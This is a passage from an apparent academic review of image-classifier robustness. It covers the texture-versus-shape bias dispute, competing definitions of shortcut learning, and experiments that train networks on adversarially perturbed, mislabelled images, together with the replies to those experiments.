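Texture predicts the label well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. To make texture useless, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting. The patch-based network scored only 10.0% on these pictures. When a normal ResNet-50 trained on them was tested on the cue-conflict images, 81% of the answers that matched either shape or texture matched shape, compared with 22% for one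 trained on the ordinary photographs. The architecture can therefore learn to favour shape when texture doesn't predict the label.

### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The "texture" also included colours and pieces of shape. It covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports the objection about the background. In that study, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background of each cue-conflict image was gradually changed from white back to its original texture.

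Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture by smoothing the images with a filter that largely preserves edges. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

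| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. But their comparison between shape and texture is weaker than it looks because the image alterations were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, shuffling on a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture information.

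Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape. They then compared blurs and warps that made the categories equally hard to tell apart from a fixed set of hand-designed features. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture after all. But blurring also damages edges, so some of that loss may come from shape.

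*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on shape and texture in separate images, designed to be about equally recognisable. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. CNNs also had trouble recognising either cue in the cue-conflict images. With every ImageNet label available, they named the shape in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%, on average. Limiting the labels to the benchmark's categories raised this to 20% and 30%, so the published shape and texture percentages leave out about half of the answers, those that named neither.

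Jiang and colleagues point out that the cue-conflict experiments measure which cue a network follows when two disagree, while the suppression experiments measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. ResNet-50 favours texture in the original cue-conflict images, but this does not show that it ignores shape in ordinary photographs. The suppression results suggest that it uses both.

### Problems with the definition

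Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". In their cue-conflict experiment, they told participants that there was no right or wrong answer, so shape counts as the intended cue only because people chose it. Texture can also be the intended feature. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depend more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and suggest this is because texture-like patterns define classes such as fields.

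The definition also depends on which o.o.d. tests researchers run. Every rule fails on some possible data, so a failure reveals a shortcut only if the intended rule would have passed. Whether it would have passed is easy to judge for stars and moons, but Geirhos and colleagues say that intended solutions to complex problems are mostly impossible to write down. A well-chosen test can show that a network uses a shortcut, but no finite set of tests can rule shortcuts out. For example, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that a shortcut may also work on X-rays from outside sources, so even an external test can miss it.

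### Attempts at an exact definition

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts by which input features are relevant to the task, without reference to tests. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The correlation may exist in the world, as when waterbirds usually appear near water, or come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Someone still has to judge which features are relevant. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and relying on the bird's appearance would be a shortcut.

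*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) counts a network as having a shortcut bias if it relies on features differently from the statistically optimal classifier for its data. This definition is precise when researchers generate the data themselves, but it changes what counts as a shortcut in the X-ray network. An optimal classifier for the combined scans would also use the hospital, so the network would be biased only if it relied on the hospital more than that classifier does.

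*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses probabilities instead. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, which must satisfy two conditions:

- in training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in deployment: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

The spurious part thus adds information about the label y during training but none during deployment. This fits the X-ray case, where signs of pneumonia are often ambiguous and knowing the hospital helps. But it would exclude the standard example of a shortcut, the stars and moons, because shape already determines the label there and location adds no further information during training.

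Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still has no unified formal definition. Some researchers define shortcuts by o.o.d. failure, others by the lack of a causal link to the label, and others by adversarial fragility. Their own definition, for two-class tasks, compares a feature α with a feature β using pairs of inputs that agree on one feature and differ on the other. For the pairs that differ only in α, they calculate

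S(α) = E[ same prediction − same label ]

where each term is 1 if the two inputs match and 0 if they don't. S(β) is the same average for the pairs that differ only in β. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if S(α) < S(β), and the strength of the bias is half the difference.

Let α be location and β be shape. A network that classifies purely by location gives different predictions for two stars in differently labelled locations, so S(α) = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same prediction for a star and a moon in similarly labelled locations, so S(β) = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is therefore 1, the maximum, while a network that classifies by shape has a bias of 0. The calculation needs images in which location and shape disagree, but the training set has none, so someone still has to decide which other images to include.

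The definition is also so broad that even a network whose only errors are random counts as having taken a shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that if some core feature always matches the label, any network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. The network's own prediction can usually serve as the shortcut. Two inputs with the same label but different predictions give −1, and two with different labels but the same prediction give 1, so the bias is again 1.

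## Where non-robust features and shortcuts coincide and where they differ

Geirhos and colleagues link adversarial examples to shortcuts. The shortcut opportunities they identify in datasets include both the grass behind cows and high-frequency patterns (very fine detail) that people can barely see. They also write that adversarial changes modify highly predictive patterns, so adversarial examples "can at least partly be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning". They describe an attack as an out-of-distribution test on the worst-case data for a particular model. If the attack changes the prediction without changing what the image shows, they take this as a sign that "something akin to shortcut learning" may be happening.

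These cautious statements rest on the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues rather than on new experiments. Others have gone further. According to *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prevailing view is that non-robust features are opportunistic shortcuts. Li and colleagues list adversarial fragility as one of the current definitions of a shortcut. Under that definition, every non-robust feature is a shortcut, but the grass behind a cow is not, because a tiny change to the pixels cannot turn a meadow into a beach.

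### The argument that non-robust features are shortcuts

Under the definition that Geirhos and colleagues use, the argument needs three premises:

1. Non-robust features predict the label on i.i.d. tests.
2. They fail under a shift that leaves the class unchanged.
3. They are not what people intended the network to learn.

A network can ignore a non-robust feature in its data, but a shortcut is a rule that the network follows, so equating the two also requires evidence that the network uses the feature. A successful attack helps to show this, because if reversing a pattern changes the predicted label, the network must have given that pattern considerable weight.

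Premise 1 is true by definition for useful non-robust features, but an attack doesn't have to exploit such a feature. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations with wrong labels still classify ordinary images well, so at least some perturbations contain predictive patterns. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues never meant their 2019 paper to claim more than that. Their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), accepts that adversarial examples can also come from bugs, such as overfitting to a limited sample. Such a bug fails premise 1, so it is not a shortcut.

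The same reply adds that the dataset is not solely responsible for adversarial examples, because perhaps only certain architectures can learn the patterns that cause them. Shortcuts also depend on architecture. In the stars-and-moons task, the fully connected network learned to classify by location, but Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this.

### Is a tiny perturbation a fair test?

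Premise 2 seems too easy to satisfy, because every feature fails under some shift, even shape if someone covers most of the object.

Geirhos and colleagues require a good out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test to have a well-defined intended solution. Small perturbations meet this condition because they leave the right answer clear. If every pixel value in a photograph of a dog shifts by one or two brightness steps, the photograph still obviously shows a dog.

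This reply holds better for small budgets than for large ones. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that altered MNIST digits to resemble the nearest training image of a different digit, and asked 40 people to label the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21% of the altered digits. With a budget of 0.4, this rose to 37%, and to 88% when a researcher altered the digits by hand. For colour photographs, their paper cites work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. Standard networks fail at much smaller budgets (AlexNet failed at an average change of less than two steps), so the reply works well for them. It is weaker for robust networks, which attackers can only fool with larger changes.

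An attack also differs from most o.o.d. tests because the attacker designs it for one network. Researchers can test every network on the same photographs of cows by the sea, but an image designed to fool one network may not fool another. A successful attack therefore shows that the network has a weakness, but not how often it would matter in ordinary use. A new camera might destroy or preserve an invisible pattern that the network relies on. If the pattern survives every natural change, the network fails only when someone attacks it, and premise 2 holds only because Geirhos and colleagues count attacks as o.o.d. tests.

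### Signal, noise and artefacts

Premise 3 depends on what makes a pattern unintended. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed how 287 publications used the word "spurious", and found four meanings:

| A model should only use correlations that... | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| generalise to unseen data | 44% |
| are relevant to the task | 36% |
| are not harmful | 28% |
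| a person would use for the same task | 18% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some publications used several meanings. A pattern that is invisible to people clearly violates only the last and least common requirement. It might still generalise, be relevant and do no harm.

Buckner (2020), a philosopher, argued in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the debate had relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. Researchers first assumed that the patterns behind adversarial examples were noise, meaning accidents of the training set. The patterns then turned out to be predictive, which suggested that they were signal, meaning real properties of the objects. Buckner pointed out that they could also be artefacts, which are predictive but come partly from the way a device or program processes its input.

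A lens flare, for example, helps to locate the light source in a photograph, but its appearance depends on the lens as well as the light. Buckner describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. Buckner had no auras anywhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted being in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

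The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is a mathematical example. When a finite sum of sine waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

However, a pattern that people can't see is not necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner also speculates that networks may predict how proteins fold by using complex patterns spread along the whole molecule, and that these patterns resemble non-robust features. If so, discarding every pattern people can't understand would discard some real scientific knowledge.

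Buckner suggests three ways to investigate a particular pattern:

- **Trace its origin.** Image-generating networks used to produce faint checkerboards. Researchers traced these to the step length of one operation and found ways to reduce them.
- **Compare different methods.** A pattern that many different kinds of network detect is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.
- **Intervene on it.** Medicine that stops a migraine aura changes nothing else about the forest. If changing a pattern does change the thing it predicts, the pattern is probably real.

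The transfer of adversarial examples between architectures is evidence of the second kind. It suggests that many non-robust features are not artefacts of a single network. They could still be artefacts of the camera, the file compression or the choice of photographs, because all the networks learned from similar files. Premise 3 therefore has to be checked for each pattern separately. Even then, the answer may depend on the purpose, since a lens flare that spoils a measurement may be an effect that a film director wants.

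### Four combinations

Robustness and intention are separate questions, so a feature can have any combination of the two.

| | Intended | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | The shape of an animal | The grass behind a cow |
| **Non-robust** | A faint but genuine sign of disease | An invisible pattern that predicts the label only in this dataset |

The table assumes a small budget and a fixed task. It also simplifies, because robustness is defined for functions of the pixels, not for objects in the scene. A network that detects grass by its overall colour uses a robust feature, but one that detects it by the finest detail of the blades may be using a non-robust one.

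MNIST contains a robust shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum predicts the digit 8 fairly well. This count is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4, since most MNIST pixels are too close to black or white for such a change to push them past the halfway point. It is a shortcut because people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels, and a thinly drawn 8 would have fewer of them.

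### Adversarial training can strengthen shortcuts

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often increases a network's reliance on shortcuts. This suggests that some shortcuts are robust features, because adversarial training should reduce reliance on non-robust ones.

They first analysed a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. An attacker with budget ε can shift the prediction by up to ε · ‖θ‖_q, where θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖_q is their dual norm. This norm is the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 attacks, the Euclidean length for ℓ2 attacks, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks.

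Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and they are always equal in the training data. A model can put all its weight on the core feature or split it equally, and its predictions on clean data will be the same. The attacks affect the two models differently:

| Attack | Shift with weights (1, 0) | Shift with weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | 0.50ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

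Using the spurious feature forces an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker to spread the budget across both features, so adversarial training favours using it. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε, so splitting the weight gives no protection. The spurious feature does protect against an ℓ∞ attacker if it is on a larger scale. For example, if its values are three times as large as the other feature's, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same predictions, and the attacker can shift them by only ε/3.

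Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. One test compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks than in the standard network. For a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

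Two other benchmarks help identify the cause. On images with added noise or blur, which leave the background in place, each network lost roughly the same fraction of its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions, the adversarially trained networks did worse than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. This is consistent with a greater reliance on background, though the photographs also varied in viewpoint and rotation.

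A shortcut can even make a network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues slightly raised the red values in most CIFAR-10 images from five classes and the green values in most images from the other five. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. Accuracy rose up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. The researchers acknowledge that the example is contrived, and the shortcuts that improve robustness may not be the ones that cause adversarial examples.

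*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) used ordinary images to look for frequency shortcuts, where a network recognises a class from a limited set of spatial frequencies. Under attack, four networks recognised the classes with such shortcuts better than the other classes. The network with the most frequency shortcuts was also the most robust of the four. These are only correlations, and a class might both have a shortcut and be recognised under attack because it is easy to recognise.

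Adversarial training can weaken shortcuts as well as strengthen them. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies linear classifiers on artificial data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that usually does. Training on ℓ∞-perturbed data reduced reliance on the spurious feature when the spurious correlation was moderate. It also did so when the correlation was very strong, if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one.

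### Faint signs that people want a network to use

The hardest of the four combinations is a feature that is non-robust but intended. For example, a disease might brighten a small area of a scan by 5 of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can darken that area by 8 steps, leaving it 3 steps darker than it would be without the disease. The brightening is therefore a non-robust feature, even if the disease directly causes it and doctors would want a network to use it.

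An intended feature can also be visible and still be non-robust. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm can hide a small object. For example, a spot of 10 by 10 pixels might differ from its surroundings by a fifth of the brightness range in all three colour channels. Erasing it changes 300 values by 0.2 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3.5. This is within the budget of 5 used to train the ResNet-50 above, so training penalised the network for making predictions that depended on such a spot.

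In these cases, the reply to the objection against premise 2 fails because the right answer is no longer clear after the attack. If the label describes what the image shows, erasing the sign makes "healthy" the correct answer, and the network is right to change its prediction. If the label describes the patient, the correct answer is still "ill", but the attacker has removed the evidence for it. Buckner makes the related point that adversarial examples are usually artificial, so there is often no fact about what they really show.

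Requiring networks to rely on the same features as people would not solve the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues accept that in medicine we may want a network to do better than people, which could mean using signs that doctors miss. Adversarial training might make the network ignore those signs. If a sign is genuine, it may be safer to protect the scans from tampering than to train the network not to use it.

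In practice, a genuine faint sign is hard to distinguish from an invisible shortcut. A mark left by one hospital's scanner could be just as faint and predictive. Researchers could adapt Buckner's methods to check, for example, whether the pattern still predicts the disease at hospitals with other scanners, or whether it disappears when treatment cures the patient. A scanner mark should not predict the disease at those hospitals, and it should remain after the patient is cured.

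Buckner also asks this question about the two kinds of non-robust feature that Goh constructed. A sum of many weak features might be worth keeping in a mature science, somewhat like a texture we haven't learned to recognise. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one is not worth keeping, because the robust part alone predicts better.

### Both as failures under distribution shift

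In a published comment on the 2019 paper, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that its hypothesis was a special case of a familiar principle, that models fail under distribution shift because they rely on superficial correlations. They described an adversarial attack as the worst such shift and criticised the field for concentrating on tiny perturbations. They noted that adversarial training had reduced accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%, and they thought this training replaces one set of superficial patterns with another.

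Engstrom and colleagues agreed that networks should withstand much more than small perturbations. But they replied that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would remove, rather than as a result of using predictive patterns. Their main concern was that networks use patterns people don't understand, so finding more kinds of such patterns would support their thesis.

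The formal definition of a robust feature can accommodate much of what Gilmer and Hendrycks wanted, because the set of allowed perturbations Δ(x) can contain any changes. If it includes replacing the background, an attacker can put every cow on a beach and every camel on grass, and grass becomes a non-robust feature. If Δ(x) contained every change that preserves the intended class, and no others, grass and the invisible pattern would both be non-robust, while the genuine sign of disease could be robust because the attacker could no longer erase it. Non-robust features and shortcuts would then largely coincide. But writing down this set requires knowing which changes preserve the class, which is as hard as specifying the intended solution.

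Even then, the definition would be based on the worst change for each image, while most o.o.d. tests use one particular shift. This difference matters because, as Moayeri and colleagues showed, the same training can help a network against one kind of change and harm it against another.

### Excessive invariance

A network can also fail by giving the same answer when the input's true class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, called such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples and distinguished them from the usual kind, in which the answer changes but the class does not.

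Shortcut learning can make a network too sensitive to some changes and too insensitive to others. If the stars-and-moons network classifies by location, moving a star changes the network's answer even though the shape is still a star. If a moon then replaces the star in the same place, the network gives the same answer as it did for the star. Geirhos and colleagues explain that relying on some features makes a network insensitive to others, and that modern networks can ignore almost everything people use to classify an image. The definition of a non-robust feature covers only excessive sensitivity.

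Defences against one failure can make the other worse. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels in each image to turn one digit into another. When people saw a new digit, a standard network's label matched theirs 80% of the time. The labels from five networks designed to resist attacks matched only 27% to 58% of the time, although two of those networks were trained to resist a different type of change.

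The network with a proven robust accuracy of 87% had the same problem. On 100 digits that the program altered within the network's ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels for the altered digits only 63% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that no perturbation within the budget changes the digit.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on digits that they had slightly rotated and shifted before attacking them. This makes it harder for a network to rely on features such as the exact position of a stroke. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than a standard network.

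## Networks trained on adversarial perturbations alone

If adversarial perturbations contain real patterns of the target class, a new network should be able to learn that class from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on images that look mislabelled to people, because only a small perturbation connects each image to its label. Their results are the main evidence that attacks on standard networks exploit useful features of the data.

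### How the training sets are built

The experiment has six steps:

1. Train a standard network on the original images and labels.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image.
3. Run PGD on the image to find a small perturbation that makes the network classify it as t.
4. Label the altered image t and discard the original label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
6. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

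For CIFAR-10, PGD took 100 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The budget for Restricted ImageNet was 3. People still see the original object in the altered images.

The researchers made two training sets, choosing the targets differently in each. In D_rand, the target is a random class. In D_det, it is always the next class in the list, so in CIFAR-10 every cat is labeled "deer", every deer is labeled "dog", and every truck is labeled "airplane" because truck is the last class.

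The random draw for D_rand includes the original class, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its correct label. This doesn't help a network that relies on what people see, because the images labelled "deer" still show all ten classes about equally often.

### Why the fixed rule is the harder test

In D_rand, the visible object does not help predict the label, so the perturbation is the only useful signal. In D_det, the visible object predicts the label perfectly, and a network could fit the whole training set by recognising each object and giving it the corresponding wrong label, such as calling every cat a deer. That network would score close to zero on the correctly labelled test set, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

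A perturbed cat in D_det contains two cues for the label "deer": the visible cat and the deer-like patterns that PGD added. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the visible cat is still a cue for "deer", but the invisible cat patterns are a cue for "cat". Testing the network on ordinary photographs therefore shows which kind of cue it learned.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the two sets by how features correlate with the new labels:

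| Feature in the original data | Correlation in D_rand | Correlation in D_det |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but non-robust | Positive | Positive |
| Robust | About zero | Negative |
| Useless | About zero | Any value |

In the last column, "negative" means the feature still indicates the original class. The procedure only approximates this table, because nobody can list all the features in an image dataset and adjust them one by one.

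### Results

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on D_det gave the correct label 43.7% of the time, the label that the fixed rule assigns to the visible object 16.2% of the time, and some other label in the remaining 40.1% of cases. It had evidently learned from both the visible objects and the perturbations, but relied more on the perturbations.

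Networks trained on natural data may rely less heavily on non-robust features. PGD made the patterns of the target class strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image when the first network classified it, and these patterns may be much fainter in an ordinary photograph. D_det shows that a network can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, but it doesn't measure how large this difference is in a network trained on ordinary images.

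As a control, the researchers built the same sets by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's prediction, so they should add few non-robust patterns. A new network trained on this version of D_det gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. It had mostly learned to associate the visible objects with the wrong labels. Relabelling alone therefore can't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

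Restricted ImageNet needs a different baseline from CIFAR-10, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it contains. A network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% on the test set, compared with 64.4% for a network trained on D_det. The D_det result is stronger than this small gap suggests, because training on D_det would not teach a network to always predict "dog". All the dog images in D_det have another label, and the images labelled "dog" come from a single other class that makes up at most about 10% of the data.

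Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether they had fitted their training settings too closely to the CIFAR-10 test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with slightly different images, the network trained on D_rand scored 55% and the one trained on D_det scored 44%. Both scores were higher than expected from the usual relationship between accuracy on the two test sets.

The researchers also trained five architectures on a D_det set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also, after standard training, the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50. This is what we would expect if adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn similar non-robust features, although five architectures are a small sample.

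### Repetitions of the experiment

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in January 2026. Its networks scored 62.0% after training on D_rand, close to the original result, and 33.4% after training on D_det, about ten percentage points below the original result. The D_det score is still far above that of a network that learned only the visible objects. Differences in training settings might explain the gap, since the original researchers tuned their settings separately for each dataset.

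Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, tried more datasets and kinds of perturbation. Their random target labels always differed from the original class, so no training image kept its correct label. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, they used sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. These attacks changed 10 pixels in MNIST, 35 in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and 150 in CIFAR-10.

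| Attack and target | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| ℓ2, fixed rule | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| ℓ∞, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| ℓ∞, fixed rule | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| Sparse, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Sparse, fixed rule | 0.7% | 1.3% | 16.8% |

The ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10 confirm the original finding, and the score for random targets is higher than in 2019 even though none of the labels were correct. But the fixed rule failed on MNIST, where the network scored about as well as guessing with ℓ∞ perturbations and below 1% with sparse ones. In the sparse case, it must have learned almost only the visible digits. Digits are easy to recognise by shape, which may explain why the perturbations had less influence on MNIST.

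All these repetitions use images, as does a version of the experiment for medical data. None of the papers tests text or audio. Text would need a different design, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness.

### Robust feature leakage

Some of the accuracy on D_rand comes from robust features, because an attack can change these slightly too. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and which an attacker can shift by only 0.1. Random labels reduce the feature's correlation with the label to zero, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards each new label, so the correlation rises to 0.1. A network could learn this weak correlation and use it on ordinary images, where the feature is +1 or −1.

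The fixed rule prevents this. If all cats are labelled "dog" and all dogs "cat", the correlation between the robust feature and the new label is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. The feature still points to the wrong label, so learning it would reduce test accuracy.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much robust features could contribute. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixels, one for each class, as features. Because these features are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how far an attack can move them. Goh then trained a second linear classifier on D_rand using only these ten features, and it classified 23.5% of the ordinary test images correctly. The same procedure on D_det gave 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

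Goh describes the 23.5% as "out of 88%", but 88% appears to be the D_rand result for Restricted ImageNet. The matching CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%. Measured above the 10% expected from guessing, the robust features could explain 13.5 of 53.3 percentage points, or about a quarter. They may explain less, since the network trained on all of D_rand may have classified the same images correctly by other means.

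Goh points out that the true leakage could be larger than 23.5%, because a deep robust network might supply better features than a linear one. The control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a rough check. They built a version of D_rand by attacking an adversarially trained network, and the new network trained on it scored 25.2% at the end of training, though it had done better earlier. The leakage could also be smaller than 23.5%. Goh tested robustness with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, half the budget used to build D_rand, and some of the ten features might not count as robust at the full budget.

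The main conclusion rests on D_det, so neither uncertainty affects it much. Goh found no leakage in D_det and considered it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed D_det partly to exclude leakage. They still regard D_rand as evidence that attacks alter features in the data and that networks can learn from images whose labels make no sense to people.

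### Is the new network copying the old one?

The experiment also resembles distillation, in which a new network is trained to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The first network determines the perturbations and classifies every perturbed image as its target label, so the training set contains information about that network as well as about the original data. Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the new network learns by distillation, and that the perturbations are not necessary for this.

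To show this, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the training set), reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test set. The network then labelled the 50,000 training images, and Wallace kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set, more than the network trained on D_det.

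In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. The network might label a dress "8", for example. A second network trained only on the clothes and these labels classified 91.04% of MNIST test digits correctly. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothes to match MNIST raised this to 94.5%.

Wallace also made a small example with no pattern to discover. A network memorised random labels for 32 random points on a plane. A new network, trained on adversarial versions of these points with the wrong labels, gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. Since those labels were random, the new network must have recovered part of what the first one had memorised.

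Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiments also work when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying the old network's weights. It can only learn to use the same features, which they call feature distillation and regard as their own hypothesis. They also argued that if the old network had relied on patterns that don't help with new images, the new network would have learned those patterns and failed on the test images.

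They explain Wallace's CIFAR-10 result in the same way. A partly trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such mistakes would learn to connect green with frogs, which helps on the test set. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without using non-robust features, since a green background is visible and a small perturbation cannot remove it. The fixed rule in D_det prevents visible features from helping in this way, because it gives all cats the same wrong label whether or not they look like deer.

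Another reply is that a deep network takes more examples to copy than a linear classifier. For a linear classifier with d inputs, d + 1 labelled random points can be enough. A deep network is so flexible that even its labels for a whole training set do not determine what it does on other inputs. Engstrom and colleagues cite a study that failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. This argument is weaker than the others, since Wallace's second MNIST network recovered most of the first one's ability from pictures of clothes.

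Their best argument against pure copying comes from a dataset from which a new network does not learn to classify ordinary images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built it from adversarial examples that fool the network they target but do not transfer to other networks. The labels match the targeted network's answers, as they do in D_det. If this agreement were enough, the new network should have learned from both datasets, so the content of the perturbations must matter too.

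A network's ability to fit the mislabelled training set is much weaker evidence that it has learned useful features than its accuracy on the test set. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step adversarial perturbations by their labels even when the attacked network has two layers with random weights, and so has learned nothing about the data. The attack itself puts information about the label into the perturbation, so a second network may easily learn the labels without learning any feature that works on ordinary images.

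### A geometric alternative

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the experiment without assuming that perturbations contain features of the target class. In this model, natural images lie on a thin surface within the larger space of possible pixel values, and the network's decision boundary stays close to that surface. In the paper's example, the boundary passes slightly below the images of cats and slightly above the images of guacamole. An attacker can therefore change the network's label by moving an image a short distance off the surface.

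A perturbed cat image ends up just below the boundary with the label "guacamole", and a perturbed guacamole image ends up just above it with the label "cat". A second network can separate these examples by again placing its boundary below the original cat images and above the original guacamole images. Ordinary test images lie on the same surface as the original images, so the second network classifies them correctly.

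In this account, height above the surface is not a useful feature of natural images, because they all have roughly the same height. The second network succeeds because it recovers the first network's decision boundary. But this account seems to require only that the perturbations cross the boundary, and Nakkiran's do that too. Without some further condition, it would predict that a network could also learn from Nakkiran's examples.

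### What the proofs show

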